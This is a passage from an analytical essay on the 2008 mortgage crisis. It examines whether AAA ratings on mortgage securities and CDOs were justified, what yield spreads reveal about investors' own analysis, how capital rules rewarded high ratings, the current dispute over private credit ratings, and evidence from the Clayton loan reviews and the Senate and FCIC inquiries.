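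Catering also does not easily explain why top ratings stayed in place after the market collapsed. If agencies inflated ratings only to win new business, they should have corrected them once that business disappeared. New issues nearly stopped after mid-2007, and the cost of insuring AAA subprime securities against default jumped in August and November 2007. Yet Moody's downgraded almost no Aaa mortgage securities until the middle of 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

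The delay is evidence that fees from new deals were not the only problem. Moody's analysts may have honestly expected the securities to recover. In April 2007, they predicted that pools of 2006 subprime loans would generally lose 6 to 8 percent, too little to threaten many securities rated A or higher. But an agency that had inflated its ratings might also have been slow to admit it, and agencies say that investors want stable ratings. Having issuers pay for ratings probably made errors worse, especially on CDOs, but agencies paid by investors could have made the same mistake about house prices.

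### Whether the AAA rating promised too much

Pollanen (2026), in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, argues that even a perfectly honest agency could not have justified its AAA ratings on CDOs, because nobody had enough information to be that certain. The argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let π be the base rate, the share of securities submitted for a AAA rating that will turn out safe, and let τ be how often a AAA rating is supposed to be right. The agency's discrimination, Λ, is the chance that it gives a safe security AAA divided by the chance that it gives an unsafe one AAA. Then it needs

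Λ ≥ [τ / (1 − τ)] × [(1 − π) / π].

Suppose an agency rates 10,000 safe securities and 10,000 unsafe ones, and gives AAA to all the safe ones. If it wants 99.99 percent of its AAA ratings to be right, it can give AAA to only one of the unsafe securities, so it has to be about 10,000 times as likely to give AAA to a safe security as to an unsafe one. The table gives the required ratio for other cases.

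| Share of candidates that are safe | Ratio needed for 99.9% reliability | Ratio needed for 99.99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,996 | 39,996 |
| 50% | 999 | 9,999 |
| 90% | 111 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 10 | 101 |

Published models of credit risk typically rank a random good borrower above a random bad one 80 to 90 percent of the time. Pollanen calculates that a model at the top of that range would approve good borrowers at about 100 times the rate of bad ones if it approved one in every 1,000 bad borrowers, assuming that the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. If half of the candidates for a AAA rating are safe, a ratio of 100 makes the rating about 99 percent reliable. Corporate bonds are an easier case. A ratio of about 100 is enough for them because perhaps 99 percent of the companies that seek a AAA rating are safe.

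The formula is correct, but Pollanen's inputs are open to question. The base rate of 50 percent comes from the crash. Pollanen cites the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's finding that 83 percent of the mortgage tranches Moody's rated Aaa in 2006 were later downgraded, and notes that CDOs did even worse. But the tranches failed together because house prices fell, so they are closer to one observation than to thousands. If there was a 5 percent chance in 2006 of a crash in which 90 percent of the tranches would fail, and none would fail otherwise, then a tranche had a 95.5 percent chance of being safe, and the required ratio falls from about 10,000 to about 470.

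That example doesn't justify the ratings, though, because a rating that is right 95.5 percent of the time is still far short of 99.99 percent. To be 99.99 percent reliable, a tranche would have to survive the crash, and better sorting would help little if nearly every tranche failed in it.

Pollanen also counts a security as a failure if an agency downgrades it below investment grade within five years, but a AAA rating is a prediction about repayment. By early 2010, just under 10 percent of the 2006 Aaa mortgage tranches had missed a payment of principal, so the base rate of success by that measure would be about 90 percent. It would be about 20 percent for the Aaa tranches of 2006 CDOs, 80 percent of which missed payments. The argument is much stronger for CDOs than for ordinary mortgage securities.

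The weakest step in Pollanen's argument is the limit of 100 on the agencies' discrimination. Pollanen takes this limit from models that predict defaults by borrowers and does not estimate it for tranches. An agency can't make a borrower safer, but it can make a tranche safer by refusing to rate it AAA until the tranches below it are larger. Pollanen acknowledges that this could raise the limit without any new information about the loans. The argument is still good evidence that agencies had no basis for promising near-certainty on so large a share of each CDO, but it doesn't prove that a AAA tranche was impossible.

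### Why most AAA securities were downgraded but few lost much

By the end of 2013, AAA mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost only 2.2 percent of their principal. Ospina and Uhlig calculated this in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), using monthly payment records for nearly all the securities in the private market, excluding CDOs.

| Securities issued up to 2008 | Original value ($ billion) | Principal lost by the end of 2013 |
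|---|---|---|
| AAA, backed by prime loans | 1,173 | 1.3% |
| AAA, backed by Alt-A loans | 1,210 | 6.5% |
| AAA, backed by subprime loans | 980 | 0.4% |
| Other investment-grade, backed by subprime loans | 204 | 51.4% |
| All private mortgage securities | 4,966 | 6.3% |

These losses are compatible with the 83 percent downgrade rate because an agency can downgrade a security when its outlook worsens, even if no payment has been missed. Suppose the junior tranches protect a AAA tranche against the first $20 million of losses, and the pool has already lost $15 million. The AAA tranche has lost nothing, but only $5 million of its protection remains. The agency is right to downgrade the tranche, although it may still pay in full.

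The two figures also cover different years. The downgrade rate is for 2006, one of the worst years, while the 2.2 percent loss figure includes older securities that lost almost nothing. AAA securities issued between 2006 and 2008 lost 4.8 percent. Losses were uneven. Across all ratings, about 65 percent of securities by value lost less than 5 percent of their principal, while nearly 20 percent lost almost everything.

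AAA securities backed by subprime loans, which went to the weakest borrowers, did best, probably because the agencies knew these loans were risky and required about two and a half times as much protection as for Alt-A deals. Many subprime borrowers defaulted, but the junior tranches bore most of the loss. This is the best evidence against reading Pollanen's argument as proof that safe tranches were impossible, because enough protection made up for much of what the agencies didn't know.

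Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the errors in AAA ratings were modest. That is a fair response to the popular story that AAA subprime securities became nearly worthless, but it is too generous by the standard the rating was supposed to meet. Moody's limit for an Aaa security was an expected loss of 0.0055 percent over ten years, and the actual loss was 400 times that.

An expected loss is an average over good and bad outcomes, so a large loss in one crash doesn't prove that a rating was wrong. But if these securities lost 2.2 percent in a crash and nothing otherwise, Aaa was justified only if the chance of such a crash within ten years was below 1 in 400. For the subprime securities, it had to be below about 1 in 75. House prices had last fallen nationally in the Great Depression, about 75 years earlier, so even a 1 in 75 chance looks too low for a ten-year period.

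The AAA ratings on CDOs, which the agencies had based on other ratings, were much worse. Moody's had downgraded more than 90 percent of the 2006 Aaa CDO tranches by the end of 2008, and most of them missed payments. Ospina and Uhlig leave CDOs out partly because CDO losses only redistribute losses on the mortgage securities inside them. That is a good reason to exclude them when adding up total losses, but not when judging how accurate the ratings were.

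A downgrade could also harm a bank before a security missed any payments. Under US rules from 2001, a bank needed five times as much capital for a BBB mortgage security as for a AAA one, and ten times as much for one rated BB. A bank that held $2 million of capital against its AAA securities would need $20 million if they fell to BB. If it couldn't raise the money, it might have to sell at crisis prices and take a large loss on securities that later paid almost in full.

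## Prices and holdings as evidence of investors' own analysis

Researchers can't tell from later losses whether the buyer of a AAA security trusted the rating or studied the loans and reached the same view, so they look at what investors paid.

### How the test works

Researchers usually measure the price by the yield spread, the extra interest a security pays over a safe benchmark such as US government bonds. A lower price means a higher spread. Suppose two BBB securities are issued in the same month, one with a spread of 1.5 percentage points and the other with 2. The second should tend to perform worse than the first if buyers looked at the loans, but not if they looked only at the rating.

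Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, applied this test to 67,412 securities from 5,712 US mortgage deals issued between 2003 and 2007. The main equation has the form

chance of a downgrade = f(a + b × spread + rating + other features),

where f turns the sum into a probability. The equation has a separate term for each rating, so b measures only what the spread adds to the rating. The other features include the quarter of issue, the security's expected life and its type. Adelino deliberately left out facts about the loans, such as credit scores, so that the spread could reflect whatever investors had learned from them.

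Spreads also compensate investors for risks other than default, such as borrowers repaying early. This makes them a noisy measure of what investors thought about the loans, so a weak result could mean either that investors did no research or that the noise hid its effect.

### Informed buyers below AAA

Investors as a group did not rely only on ratings. Adelino found that securities at the 75th percentile of spreads had a 12 to 18 percent higher chance of being downgraded, and a 23 to 33 percent higher chance of defaulting, than those at the 25th percentile. Adelino had no data on missed payments, so "default" here means a fall to a rating of CC or lower. Spreads predicted these outcomes about as well for securities from late in the boom as for earlier ones, which is evidence against the idea that investors came to rely more on ratings as the market grew.

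But this result held only for securities rated below AAA. For each rating from AA down to BB, the same move in spreads raised the chance of a downgrade by 5 to 9 percent. For AAA securities, Adelino found no reliable relationship, and in some tests those with higher spreads did better. The agencies had downgraded 16 percent of the AAA securities by September 2008, so there were many downgrades to predict.

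Adelino also looked at cases where investors and agencies disagreed. The agencies considered A-rated securities with unusually high spreads safer than BBB-rated securities with unusually low ones, but the spreads suggested that investors considered the A-rated group riskier. The A-rated group's downgrade rate was 11 percentage points higher, or 4 points higher after adjusting for the type of security and other features. When investors and agencies disagreed about whether AAA or AA securities were safer, the agencies were usually right, except where the disagreement was extreme.

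This pattern makes sense if research is expensive. Suppose a good loan pool worth 100 will lose 5, a bad one will lose 15, and the junior tranches bear the first 20 of losses. A junior buyer who can tell the pools apart avoids an extra loss of 10. A senior buyer gains nothing, because the senior tranche pays in full either way. In the largest quarter of deals, where an investor could spread the cost of research over a bigger purchase, AAA spreads did predict downgrades. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, which implies that prices contain more information where research is cheap.

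The two kinds of security also had different buyers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought large amounts of private mortgage securities, and 99 percent of Fannie Mae's were AAA, according to its report for the third quarter of 2007. Specialized mortgage funds and CDOs bought more of the lower tranches. Adelino considers CDOs well-informed buyers because the banks that arranged mortgage deals often arranged CDOs too.

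That last point is hard to reconcile with the statement by Wing Chau, the CDO manager, that he had relied on the rating agencies. But a few careful buyers can be enough to make prices informative, since other buyers pay the prices those few help set. Adelino's results therefore show that some buyers of lower tranches did their own analysis, but they don't show that most did.

### A different result for AAA securities in Europe

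Deku, Kara and Semeyutin (2020), in *The predictive strength of MBS yield spreads during asset bubbles*, found that spreads predicted downgrades of AAA securities as well. They studied 4,203 mortgage securities issued in 12 European countries between 1999 and June 2007, and followed their ratings through 2014. Among AAA securities issued from 2005 on, each extra 0.01 percentage point of spread raised the odds of a downgrade by about 12 percent. This is a large effect, since the average AAA spread was only 0.18 percentage points. For AAA securities issued before 2005, the effect was close to zero.

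Deku and colleagues conclude that investors recognized the bubble and trusted ratings less while it lasted. Buyers in Europe may well have been more careful, because the market was newer and had no equivalent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But the study covers the euro area's debt crisis, when agencies downgraded many securities from countries such as Spain and Italy partly because those countries' governments had become less creditworthy. The main equation doesn't adjust for country, so if investors had asked for slightly more interest on Spanish securities than on Dutch ones, spreads would predict downgrades even if no investor had examined the loans.

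The European result is therefore weaker evidence that investors researched the loans than it first appears. Adelino's finding for AAA may also be too strong. Deku and colleagues report that a 2016 study of US securities by Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that spreads helped predict trouble at AAA, though less than at lower ratings.

### What buyers noticed and what they missed

Prices can reflect investors' own research and still depend too much on ratings. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) presents preliminary evidence of this. Ratings were closely related to prices even after the researchers adjusted for many facts about the securities and the loans, but the part of the rating that these facts did not explain was much less useful for predicting defaults.

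This is consistent with Adelino. Suppose a lower rating should reduce a security's price by 2, and a warning sign in the loan data should reduce it by 4. If investors instead take off 5 for the rating and 1 for the warning sign, spreads will predict some trouble that the rating misses, but prices will still follow ratings too closely.

Investors seem to have doubted some ratings. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) compared securities from large and small issuers. Large issuers brought the agencies more business, so an agency had more reason to please them. In 2004–2006, securities from large issuers paid spreads about 10 percent higher than similar securities with the same rating from small issuers, a difference of about 0.15 percentage points a year. Buyers of AAA securities also demanded the extra interest. There was no significant difference in calmer years.

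Investors also demanded higher interest rates when an arranger might have shopped for a rating. Below AAA, securities with one rating paid spreads about 9 percent higher than those with three. When the agencies disagreed about a security, its spread was about 10 percent higher.

The doubts about large issuers were justified. By April 2009, the prices of their 2004–2006 securities had fallen about 10 percent more than those of similar securities from small issuers. It is harder to say whether investors had asked for enough extra yield. A premium of 0.15 points a year adds up to 0.75 over five years on an investment of 100. If a small issuer's security fell by 40 and a large issuer's by 44, the premium would cover the extra loss only if the chance of such a crash was below about one in five. A chance that high seems unlikely by the standards of 2005, so the premium seems generous. Large issuers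 might also have paid more simply because they had more securities to sell.

Buyers seem to have worried less about complexity. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, scored deals by how many tranches and loan groups they had and by the length of the prospectus and two of its sections. The most complex deal had 68 tranches, 10 loan groups and a 391-page prospectus supplement. A one standard deviation increase in complexity raised the chance that a AAA security would default by 6.2 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent. Yet the more complex securities paid slightly lower spreads. The study records whether a security defaulted but not how much it lost, so the 37 percent default rate is compatible with the small average losses on AAA securities.

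Adjusting for how the loans performed made little difference, so worse loans in complex deals do not seem to be the main explanation. Ghent and colleagues suggest that complicated rules let cash go to the junior tranches while the loans were doing well, leaving less to protect the senior ones later. The issuer usually owned the most junior tranche, so it gained from this.

He and colleagues found the opposite for prices, with AAA securities from deals with more tranches paying higher yields. The studies cover different securities, and counting tranches is a cruder measure than reading the prospectus. A buyer can count tranches in a minute but needs days to work out how 68 of them share the cash. This difference in effort would also explain why AAA buyers reacted to the issuer's name but, in Adelino's data, not to the quality of the pool.

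### Rules that rewarded a high rating

A bank could have reason to buy AAA securities even if it ignored the agencies' opinions. US banks generally had to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. From 2002, a AAA mortgage security had a weight of 20 percent, the same as debt from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of AAA mortgage securities.

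A bank had to hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million BBB security, $6.4 million more than against a AAA security of the same size. If capital cost the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the AAA rating saved it $640,000 a year. The bank would therefore accept 0.64 percentage points less interest on the AAA security even if it thought the two were equally risky.

Banks could reduce their capital requirement further by using conduits, separate companies that borrowed short-term to buy long-term securities. The sponsoring bank usually guaranteed that the conduit could repay its lenders, so the bank still carried the risk. After a ruling by US regulators in July 2004, these arrangements cut the requirement to zero, according to He and colleagues. The market for the conduits' short-term debt grew from about $600 billion to $1.2 trillion by the summer of 2007.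 Adelino cites a Moody's report that the conduits US banks had set up to invest in securities held about 94 percent of their assets in AAA securities.

Other investors had similar rules. Money market funds, which bought much of the conduits' debt, could generally hold only debt with one of the two highest short-term ratings. US states regulate insurers and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under a rule the NAIC adopted in 2004, its own analysts no longer had to review a bond if a recognized agency had rated it. The rating automatically determined how much capital the insurer had to hold against the bond.

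Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls a rating used in this way a "regulatory license." On this view, investors and issuers value a rating because it gives them access to a market or a lower capital requirement, even if it contains no information about risk. The strongest version of this view does not fit mortgage securities, whose ratings did contain some information. But it offers another explanation for prices that followed ratings too closely. If a AAA rating saves a bank 0.64 points a year, the bank can pay more for the security because of that saving without having misjudged the risk.

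When investors rely on the rating, some of the risk falls on those the capital was meant to protect. An insurer that suspects a AAA security deserves only a BBB rating may still buy it, because the rule lets the insurer hold less capital against it. Its policyholders then have less protection than the rule intended, and the insurer may know this.

### Mistaken rather than careless

Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen argued in a 2012 paper that investors had plenty of information and understood it well, but were too optimistic about house prices. Foote and Willen also worked on the study of underwriting software that attributed the boom to optimism. The 2012 paper's best evidence is a 2005 forecast by Lehman Brothers analysts for a pool of subprime loans. The analysts estimated that the pool would lose about 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years,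 but only about 6 percent in their main scenario. They understood the effects of a crash quite well but badly underestimated its likelihood, giving the severe case a 5 percent chance.

The forecast also suggests another reading of Adelino's result. In the New Century deal described earlier, more than 20 percent of the pool ranked below the AAA classes, so a loss of 17 percent would not have reached them. A AAA buyer who had done the analysis and agreed with Lehman would have seen no need to distinguish between AAA securities, so the spreads would look the same as those set by a buyer who had done no analysis.

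Adelino replies that house prices were a well-known risk and that buyers of lower tranches priced it. This is good reason to think that some AAA buyers could have done so too, but it is weaker evidence that they were careless, because a moderate fall in prices would hurt a BBB tranche long before it threatened a AAA one. Ghent and colleagues combine the two explanations. Investors who think a large fall in house prices is very unlikely have less reason to spend time reading the rules of a complicated deal.

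Foote, Gerardi and Willen also point out that mortgage insiders, including the banks that had kept CDO tranches, lost the most in the crash. This suggests that the banks believed in what they were selling.

But a bank's employees may not share its losses, because a trader can collect several years of bonuses before a security fails. In a 2010 article, Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took about $1.4 billion out of Bear Stearns, and about $1 billion out of Lehman Brothers, through bonuses and share sales. People paid this way could profit from a security even if they knew it was bad.

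In a 2014 study, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong avoided this problem by looking at what securitization managers did with their own homes. They compared 400 mid-level managers with stock analysts and with lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate. Managers who expected a crash could have sold a house, moved somewhere cheaper or put off buying. On average, the securitization managers did none of these more than the other groups, and some bought second homes or larger houses in the middle of the boom.

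People may keep a house they think is overpriced because their children go to school nearby, but this is true of lawyers too, and it doesn't explain buying a second home. The study is good evidence that the average manager did not foresee a national crash. It is weaker evidence about whether managers knew that particular loans were bad. Someone in New York could expect subprime borrowers in California to default and still feel safe buying a house in Connecticut. The study also doesn't examine the positions of institutional investors, as Deku and colleagues point out.

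Optimism explains the AAA prices and the insiders' losses better than carelessness does. But it doesn't excuse the buyers of AAA tranches in CDOs, who needed to know how mortgage pools would behave together. Even someone who gave a crash only a 5 percent chance should have wanted to know whether it would wipe out the investment.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

If investors relied on ratings mainly because the law rewarded it, they should have changed their behavior when the law changed. In 2010, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators, for example, adopted a formula that sets the capital banks must hold against a tranche based partly on the share of loans that are behind on payments and how much of the pool ranks below the tranche.

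Partnoy argues that the reform failed. Some rules still referred to ratings in 2017, and regulated institutions continued to rely on them mechanically. Partnoy had criticized the legal use of ratings since 1999, so this is not a neutral assessment. If Partnoy is right, the legal reward may never have been the main reason for relying on ratings, or it may have survived in areas the reform did not cover, such as investment mandates and state insurance rules.

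A rule change by insurance regulators is more informative. In 2009, the NAIC stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for private residential mortgage securities and hired PIMCO, an asset manager, to estimate the losses on each one. The requirement then depended on how much PIMCO expected a security to repay compared with its value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose PIMCO expected a bond with a face value of 100 to repay 70. An insurer that valued it at 95 had an expected loss of 25 and needed a lot of capital. One that had already written it down to 65 had no further expected loss and needed very little.

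Bo Becker and Marcus Opp reported in a 2013 working paper that the new system, together with a similar change for commercial mortgage securities, had cut insurers' capital requirements for these securities from about $19 billion to less than $4 billion by 2012. In a later study with Farzad Saidi, they found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. The difference was largest at insurers short of capital. Life insurers also bought more of the new, riskier mortgage securities.

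This suggests that insurers had been selling downgraded securities because of the capital rule, not because the downgrades told them something new about the risk. That supports the idea of a regulatory license. But the reform changed both who measured the risk and how much capital a given risk required, so it can't show how insurers would behave if regulators replaced ratings and kept requirements equally strict. The reform also largely removed the old system's protection against losses worse than expected, which shows that regulators can make investors rely less on ratings and still leave policyholders less safe.

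### The dispute over private credit ratings

State insurance regulators still use ratings for most other bonds. The same problem has returned in private credit, where funds and insurers lend directly to companies instead of buying public bonds. Many of these loans have private letter ratings, which the agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), by the securitization trade association SFA, reports that such ratings made up 42 percent of the securities filings the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25 percent in 2023. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings insurers use.

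An NAIC report found that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the assessments of the association's own analysts, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A−. The Financial Times described the report's findings in articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a European rating agency, later submitted to regulators. The gap was about 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Of the 109 securities that moved from an NAIC assessment to a private rating in 2023, about 80 percent got a better grade and 4 percent got a worse one. According to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, the difference moved 17 securities from high yield to investment grade.

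Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the smaller agencies, called the research "statistically unsound" after its competitor Fitch cited it. On May 15, 2025, the NAIC (2025) withdrew the report for "further editorial work," adding that others could misconstrue or misuse its research.

An insurer has most reason to pay for a private rating when it thinks the NAIC's grade is too low, so the 109 securities were not a random sample. The comparison also can't show whose ratings were right, which would require knowing which loans later defaulted. But the gap matters even if the private ratings are accurate, because two insurers with identical loans may hold different amounts of capital depending on whose rating they bought. The Financial Times cited an estimate by Absolute Strategy Research that US life insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion of capital if private ratings matched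 the NAIC's assessments.

Insurance regulators have been open about how little they check the rating agencies. In *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, a March 2026 brief for the NAIC, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne write that regulators were relying on rating agencies "with no oversight" beyond the federal registration required of every agency. They want to replace "blind reliance" with "informed reliance," in which regulators would keep using ratings but challenge those that look unreasonable.

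A challenge works as follows:

1. A regulator or NAIC analyst flags a rating that seems unreasonable.
2. A committee of NAIC experts decides whether to open a review.
3. Insurers that hold the security have 45 days to supply information, with a possible extension of another 45.
4. The analysts make their own assessment. They can go further only if it differs from the rating by at least three notches.
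5. A group of state regulators hears both sides and votes on whether to disqualify the rating.

Three notches is a high threshold, since the average gap between private ratings and the NAIC's own assessments in the withdrawn report was slightly smaller. An insurer that loses can also use a rating from another approved agency, if the security has one, so the process does little to stop insurers from shopping for a second lenient rating. Regulators say they want to use this power only in the most egregious cases.

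The process started later than planned. Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* gives January 1, 2026 as the planned start, but KBRA's *Private Credit* reports that the NAIC delayed it. Draft minutes from August 2026, in NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026), show that the process was operational by then. At the same meetings, regulators sent back for revision a separate plan to vet the rating agencies. St. Clair's *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (2026) reports that in October US life insurers were resisting a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities.

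Britain has taken a stricter position. Gareth Truran of the Bank of England said in an April 2026 speech that insurers may use private ratings to inform their own assessments but not to replace them, according to an article by the news service 9fin in Scope Ratings' submission. The European Union's rules on rating agencies do not cover private ratings. In April 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, asked for evidence on their uses and risks (ESMA 2026). According to a notice from Spain's regulator, the CNMV, ESMA wants to know whether agencies prepare private ratings as carefully as public ones.

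MFA, which represents investment funds, told ESMA that investors typically use private ratings alongside their own analysis, not instead of it. This may be true of many investors. Large insurers employ their own credit analysts, and they may want the rating mainly for its effect on their capital requirements. But an outsider can't test the claim as Adelino tested mortgage investors, because the ratings are confidential and most of the loans have no public price. State regulators could test it more easily, since insurers report both the ratings and the interest rates on the bonds they hold. Even they would have to wait for enough loans to fail, and private credit on this scale has not yet been through a long downturn.

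## Official inquiries and loss estimates on who bore the cost

Two official inquiries could demand documents and sworn testimony, so they could directly examine what people inside a bank or rating agency knew about a security. Market prices show only what investors would pay for it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission held 19 days of public hearings and interviewed more than 700 witnesses, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report* (2011). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican, studied a few firms closely. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), draws on over 150 interviews and tens of millions of pages of documents.

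### Loans that failed a review

Before buying a pool of loans, an investment bank often hired a due-diligence firm to check a sample. Reviewers at Clayton Holdings, the largest of these firms, compared each loan file with the originator's guidelines and any extra limits the buyer had set. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010), a statement to the Commission, describes Clayton's three main grades. A loan got a 1 if it met the guidelines, a 2 if it broke one but had enough strengths to make up for it, and a 3 if it broke one and lacked those strengths. The buyer could waive a 3 and take the loan anyway.

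Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans for 23 banks between January 2006 and June 2007, and 28 percent of them failed the review. The buyers waived 39 percent of those failures. The table uses figures reported by HuffPost, and its last column is the product of the first two.

| Buyer | Loans that failed | Failures the buyer waived | Waived loans as a share of all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac | 35% | 60% | 21% |
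| Morgan Stanley | 37% | 56% | 21% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| All clients | 28% | 39% | 11% |

A failing grade did not always mean a bad loan. Some loans failed because the income was implausible for the borrower's job, but others failed because the credit score was 640 and the guideline required 650. A buyer with strict limits would also see more failures, which is how Beal explained Deutsche Bank's high rate. Clayton generally didn't know which loans its clients went on to buy.

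Other evidence suggests that the failure rate was too low. Clayton did not check whether the documents in a file were genuine, so a loan with a convincing false pay slip could receive a grade of 1. One reviewer testified that supervisors often relayed buyers' wishes to approve loans that broke the guidelines, according to a transcript in *Why the Banks Were Thrilled About $8.5B Settlement* (2013).

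The loans that nobody reviewed probably mattered more than the waivers, which drew most of the attention. Clients usually chose 10 to 20 percent of a pool for review, and sometimes as little as 5 percent. Suppose a bank buys a pool of 10,000 loans and has Clayton check a random 1,000. At the average rates, 280 fail, and the bank waives 109 of them and rejects 171. About 2,520 of the other 9,000 loans would also have failed, and the bank buys them all. The review cuts the share of failing loans from 28 percent to about 27 percent. Even if the bank had waived nothing, the share would have fallen only to about 26 percent. The failure rate among the unreviewed loans may have been lower than this example assumes, because some clients deliberately sent Clayton the riskiest loans.

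Sellers could also resubmit a rejected loan in another pool. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, told the Commission that he had heard of a "three strikes" rule, under which a seller gave up on a loan only after it had failed three times (hearing transcript posted by Mehta, 2010, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). If reviewers check a random 10 percent of each pool, a loan that has been rejected once has only a 1 in 100 chance of being caught both of the next two times.

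Buyers used Clayton's findings mainly to bargain with the seller over price. Johnson said he had seen only one prospectus, for a European deal, that mentioned them. He also testified that Clayton had offered its data to the three main rating agencies in 2006 and 2007. The agencies liked the idea but declined, he thought, because an agency that used the data would become stricter and lose business to the others. Johnson had been trying to sell them the service, so his account of their motives may be biased.

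The Clayton evidence supports the idea of moral hazard, though not its simplest version, in which nobody checks the loans. The banks paid for a review and learned that many loans broke the rules, but they had little reason to do more than ask for a discount. More checking by the same banks would have done little for investors unless the banks also had to share the results or keep some of the loans.

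### What lenders and rating staff knew

The Senate inquiry used Washington Mutual (WaMu), the largest US savings bank, as its main example of a lender. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), WaMu moved into riskier lending in early 2005, although its top executives had written that the housing market "signifies a bubble." High-risk loans grew from 19 percent of WaMu's lending in 2003 to 55 percent in 2006.

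WaMu also sold loans that its own staff had found to be fraudulent. A September 2008 internal review of 25 loans found that the bank had sold 11 after an investigation confirmed fraud. The sample is far too small to estimate how common fraud was, but it shows that the bank had no working control to stop such sales.

In February 2007, WaMu analysts looked at which of the bank's option ARMs were going bad. These adjustable-rate loans let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. The problem loans tended to be recent, with low credit scores and little documentation. The head of the bank's capital markets division suggested selling new ones quickly, while the bank still could. In March, the prospectus for a $2.3 billion pool stated that WaMu had used no adverse selection. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the bank had moved loans likely to go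 bad into the group from which it drew the pool.

This is direct evidence of the adverse selection that Elul could only infer from default rates. WaMu's analysts worked from credit scores and other recorded facts, so they apparently didn't need soft information to choose which loans to sell. In written testimony to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a WaMu executive replied that the bank had reviewed samples of its loans and that many buyers had long experience with mortgage securities. Buyers would not have learned from that experience how WaMu had chosen the loans.

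WaMu's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, recorded nearly 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2003 and 2008. It did not consider enforcement action until the bank began losing large sums in 2008. WaMu's fees supplied 15 percent of the agency's budget, which gave the regulator a conflict of interest much like that of a rating agency.

Emails show that some rating staff were worried well before the downgrades. In September 2006, a Standard & Poor's employee reported that the head of the group monitoring existing ratings was seeing losses of nearly 50 percent on some loans. The employee wanted to publish the data but feared it was "too much of a powder keg." In a 2004 email, Standard & Poor's managers had discussed changing the criteria for some CDOs because of an "ongoing threat of losing deals." In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, its managers were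 asked by email whether they should be concerned that the agency's share of CDO ratings had slipped to 94 percent.

These documents, from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, are better evidence of motive than the rating statistics, which can't distinguish a deliberate concession from an honest mistake. But several of the gloomiest emails came from the Standard & Poor's group that evaluated loan servicers, not from the analysts who rated the securities. Moody's had also been warning publicly about mortgage risk since July 2003.

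### What selected documents can prove

An email can prove that a particular person knew something on a particular date. If the firm stated the opposite in a prospectus, the two documents together can show that it misled investors. The WaMu and Moody's emails are good evidence of this kind.

The warnings that investigators quoted show that some people knew of the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of how many knew. If only one page in 100,000 contained a clear warning, tens of millions of pages would still give investigators hundreds to quote. Investigators had less reason to quote emails in which people expected house prices to keep rising. They also chose firms that had failed or were already under suspicion, and did not compare them with careful lenders, whose staff may have sent similar warnings. The study of securitization managers' own homes found that the average manager did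 not prepare for a crash. That is consistent with the inquiries' findings, because a few well-informed people could have written the warnings they quoted.

Clayton's totals are stronger evidence of frequency because they cover every loan it reviewed in an 18-month period. But no document can show what would have happened if the people who knew had acted. If a bank had refused WaMu's loans, WaMu might have changed its lending, or another bank might have bought the loans.

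### One commission, three explanations

The Commission's ten members could not agree on a cause. Six Democrats endorsed the main report, three Republicans wrote a joint dissent, and a fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate one.

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and put much of the blame on weak regulation and reckless management. It faulted institutions for trading securities "they never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective." These are different failures, because a bank that never examined a security needed to do more checking, while one that knew it was defective had already checked. The majority also thought that financial firms and rating agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgment, but this is a criticism of risk management in general, not a finding about underwriting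 software.

In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas objected that the majority had listed everything that went wrong without separating essential causes from incidental ones. They named ten essential causes, including cheap credit from abroad, a housing bubble, bad ratings, too little capital and too much short-term borrowing. They agreed with the majority that investors, especially buyers of CDOs, had relied too heavily on ratings. They doubted that fraud was an essential cause, because lenders could make huge numbers of bad loans legally.

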